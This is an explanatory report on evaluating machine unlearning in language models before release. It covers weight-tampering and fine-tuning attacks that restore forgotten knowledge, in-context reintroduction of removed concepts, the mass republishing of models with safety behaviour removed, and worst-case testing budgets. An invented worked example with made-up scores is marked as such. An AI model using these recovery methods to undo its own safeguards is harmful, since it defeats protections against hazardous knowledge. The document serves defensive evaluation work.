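$$\Delta = \eta\,G^{-1}g,$$

where *g* is the direction that lowers the probability of forget-set text fastest, *G* measures how sensitive the model's other answers are to each change in the weights, and η is the step size. Suppose a model had only two weights, *g* pushed equally on both, and the model's other answers were 100 times as sensitive to the first as to the second. If the two weights had separate effects, K-FADE would change the first weight by only a hundredth as much as the second.

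The provider can store the total weight change from unlearning and add it again after a customer fine-tunes the model. McKinney and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened K-FADE's unlearning, but adding the stored change again often restored it. This worked consistently better than doing the same with other unlearning methods. McKinney and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that the unlearning will be restored, so a provider would still need to test the model after each repair.

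This repair is useless for an open-weight model, because an attacker who is trying to recover the knowledge has no reason to apply it.

### Moving from one kind of release to another

A developer can also release a model in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.AI, a Chinese company that helped write the framework, released GLM-5.3. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

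Staged release gives a developer time to find problems, but months of safe use behind an interface show little about what people could do with the weights. A developer should run tampering tests before publishing the weights, because publication is irreversible.

### Three levels of forgetting

Shankar and colleagues describe three levels of forgetting and match each to a class of attacker:

- **Behavioral suppression:** the model no longer gives the unwanted answers to ordinary prompts, though it may still hold the knowledge. They say this protects against unsophisticated black-box attackers.
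- **Representation-level attenuation:** the knowledge is weaker in the model's internal activations, but attackers may still recover part of it. This raises the cost for gray-box attackers without stopping them.
- **True forgetting:** the model is equivalent to one trained from scratch without the forget set, both in its answers and internally. They say this holds against every class of attacker, including white-box ones.

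They also match the levels to the type of material. In their view, behavioral suppression is enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text, but personal information calls for attenuation and hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting.

The levels are useful for describing a model, but they correspond less closely to types of attacker. An attacker who knows a hosted model's architecture but can only send prompts has no access to its internal activations. Weakening the knowledge inside the model (attenuation) would protect against this attacker only if it also changed the model's answers. Attenuation matters more against an attacker who can train the model or read its activations. The survey counts relearning as a gray-box attack, but relearning requires training access, which knowing the model's structure doesn't provide.

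### Why true forgetting does not stop every attacker

If a model has truly forgotten something, an attacker can't recover the old knowledge but can still teach it to the model again. For example, someone could download a model trained without any text about beekeeping and train it on beekeeping manuals, and it would learn the subject as any other model would. Proud and Fram acknowledge that no change to a model's weights can make recovery impossible, since an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch.

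True forgetting would still make an attacker's work harder, because the attacker would have to find material that contains the missing knowledge. Yoon and colleagues point out that training on harmless text should not restore that knowledge in a model retrained without it, although it often does in unlearned models.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to train the model. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that a user can put missing knowledge back through the prompt. In the paper's example, a model knows that a tiger is a big, striped cat and that a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. The developer makes it forget tigers completely. It still knows what "big", "striped" and "cat" mean, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and then ask questions about tigers. The developer could also remove the idea of stripes, but then the model would get worse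 at answering questions about zebras.

Even a black-box attacker, the weakest in the survey's scheme, can do this, so true forgetting does not fully protect against that attacker. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. A hosted service can do that, but anyone running an open-weight model can turn the filters off.

How serious this threat is depends on how much information the attacker has to supply. Defining a tiger takes a few words, but a dangerous project might depend on many facts that are hard to find. A model connected to a search engine might find some of them by itself. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the web better in their own field than non-experts do, so a model that knows nothing about a subject may also search less well. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

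The survey's claim would be more accurate if it were about how much effort an attacker needs. If a model has truly forgotten a subject, restoring that knowledge takes about as much effort as teaching the subject to a similar model that never knew it. That may be a lot if the subject appears only in scattered technical papers, and very little if a short manual covers it.

### A release criterion and a worked example

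Developers need a test that takes account of what attackers can do and how much they can spend. Proud and Fram's full criterion has two parts:

$$\Delta U(\theta;\theta_0) \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{a \in A(B),\,f \in F} M_f\big(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\big) \le \tau.$$

The first part limits the damage to other abilities. θ₀ is the original model, θ is the unlearned one, Δ*U* is the loss of ability and ε is the largest loss the developer will accept. In their programming tests, Proud and Fram allowed success rates in Python and Bash to each fall by less than 10 percentage points, and limited the damage to the model's handling of general text.

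The second part is the worst-case condition from their tests on harmless subjects. When the model runs at its released precision, no attack within budget *B* may raise its score on the forgotten subject above τ in any question format.

For example, an invented model called Harbor has unlearned sailing knots. All the numbers here are made up. The original model answered 84% of questions about knots correctly, and guessing would score 25%. The developer sets the threshold at 40% and allows other abilities to fall by up to two percentage points. Harbor's general score has fallen by one point, so it meets the damage limit.

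The developer then simulates three attackers. The black-box attacker rewords the questions. The gray-box attacker knows the model family, practices on a related public model and sends Harbor the prompts that worked best. The weight-modifying attacker has a copy of Harbor and can spend up to $100 on training it. Each attacker uses two question formats.

| Attacker | Choosing one of four answers | Judging each answer "yes" or "no" | Highest score | Result |
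|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 27% | 29% | 29% | Pass |
| Gray-box | 28% | 31% | 31% | Pass |
| Weight-modifying | 72% | 78% | 78% | Fail |

If the developer keeps Harbor behind an interface that doesn't allow fine-tuning, only the first two attackers matter:

$$\max(29\%, 31\%) = 31\% \le 40\%.$$

If the developer publishes the weights, the third one matters too:

$$\max(29\%, 31\%, 78\%) = 78\% > 40\%.$$

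Harbor therefore passes as a hosted model but fails as an open-weight one, even though the weights are the same. Testing more gray-box attackers would not change the open-weight result, because the developer can't prevent people from training a downloaded copy.

The developer should also check that each pass is unlikely to be due to chance. With 400 questions, the 31% score has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so it is well below 40%. Rounding the weights to lower precision could still change the result. If it undid some of the unlearning and raised the gray-box score to 43%, Harbor would fail even behind an interface. The threshold also has to suit the question format. Guessing scores 25% in both formats here but would score close to zero on open-ended questions, so a score of 40% on those would show much more knowledge.

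Real models have shown the same pattern. In Che and colleagues' tests, tampering usually brought back far more biology knowledge than prompt attacks did.

*BLADE* (2026) reports a similar contrast on a harmless subject, the fictional authors in TOFU. Its unlearning method held up well against four kinds of black-box attack, including reworded questions and automatically optimized prompts, but did worse when the attacker could fine-tune the model on the original forget set. That attacker already had the forgotten facts, so the fine-tuning may have partly retaught them to the model.

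### Testing for the worst case

An attacker with an unlimited budget could train a new model, so every model would fail Proud and Fram's criterion against such an attacker. Whether a model passes therefore depends on which attacker the developer assumes. One view is that only the most capable realistic attacker matters.

Tse and colleagues make the main argument for this view. They divide potential attackers into four groups:

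- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine
- professional teams
- well-resourced actors, whose money and expertise are comparable to those of the model's developer

They argue that these groups can't be assessed separately, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download. Ordinary users' lack of skill then offers little protection.

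People already republish modified models on a large scale. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, from January 2024 to early March 2026, whose publishers had intentionally removed safety behavior. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 for each original. The producers and redistributors are mostly different people (only 24% of producers also redistributed models), so a producer doesn't need to organize the distribution.

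These publishers removed refusals, though, and did not restore unlearned knowledge. Many people want a chatbot that refuses less, for harmless reasons as well as harmful ones. Far fewer would want a model with its virology knowledge restored, and publishing one might attract police attention. The counts show that a restored model could spread easily, but they don't measure how likely anyone is to make and publish one.

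A worst-case test needs to assume an attacker with a large but limited budget. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. The team assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialized data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train an equally good model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

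The resulting models were less capable overall than OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, they were roughly level with or slightly ahead of the best open-weight models of the time. These results helped persuade OpenAI to release gpt-oss. The researchers had not given the competing open-weight models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do.

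Unlike Proud and Fram's fixed threshold, this way of judging a release depends on whether the new model would make attackers more capable than the models they can already get. A developer who uses it should report those models' scores too, and has to repeat the comparison for each release because the best available model keeps changing. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each one looks acceptable by itself.

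Worst-case testing also requires many attempts. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and searched for effective settings for each combination of model and attack. Most of the defenses they tested failed under this search. A developer who tries each attack only once with standard settings could easily miss the one that works.

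### Measuring less capable attackers

The other view is that most people who might misuse a model lack the skill to recover its removed knowledge, so developers should also measure how well the model resists weaker attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users won't have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, although highly motivated attackers remain a concern. An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, says that protective training can help models resist some misuse, but people who know how to fine-tune models can often reverse that training.

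A model's size can also be a barrier. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. But once someone has restored a model, others only have to run it, which is much easier than training it.

The disagreement largely comes down to how likely it is that someone will publish a restored model. Let *q* be the share of potential misusers who could restore the model themselves, and *p* the probability that somebody publishes a restored version that the others can find and run. The expected share who can get the knowledge is

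$$q + (1-q)p.$$

Suppose 2% of would-be misusers could restore the model themselves, and the rest would need someone to publish a restored version. If the probability of publication, *p*, is 90%, the expected share of misusers who can get a restored model is about 90%, and resistance to unskilled attackers adds very little protection. If *p* is 10%, the share is about 12%, and that resistance still protects against most misusers. Nobody has good estimates of *p* for hazardous knowledge, and *p* grows with time. If the chance of publication were 10% each month, the probability of publication within a year would be about 72%. Resistance to unskilled attackers may therefore delay misuse more than it prevents it.

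In practice, developers can plan for both unsophisticated misusers and skilled attackers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that filters supplied alongside a model can help against unsophisticated misusers, even though skilled users can easily disable them. It also calls worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a crucial step before an open-weight release.

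A developer can serve both purposes by reporting the highest score at each of several budgets. Suppose Harbor scores 31% when attackers only send prompts, 52% after $5 of training and 78% after $100. A second invented model scores 31%, 33% and 78%. Both fail the $100 test by the same amount, but the second would resist an attacker who spent only $5. Reporting only the $100 score would hide this difference, and reporting only the prompt score would make both models look safe.

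Testers should tell the simulated attacker the model's architecture and family at every budget. They should also report the budget in more than one unit. Casper and colleagues list tokens, training steps, computing power and effort as competing measures. They point out that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a high step count can be falsely reassuring. Suitable training data may be harder to get than computing power, so testers should also state what data they gave the attacker and how hard it was to obtain.

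When a developer decides whether to publish weights, the score at the highest realistic attack budget should count most, because the developer can't withdraw the model if a skilled attacker restores the hazardous knowledge. Scores at lower budgets are more useful for decisions the developer can change later, such as how strictly to screen customers of a fine-tuning service.
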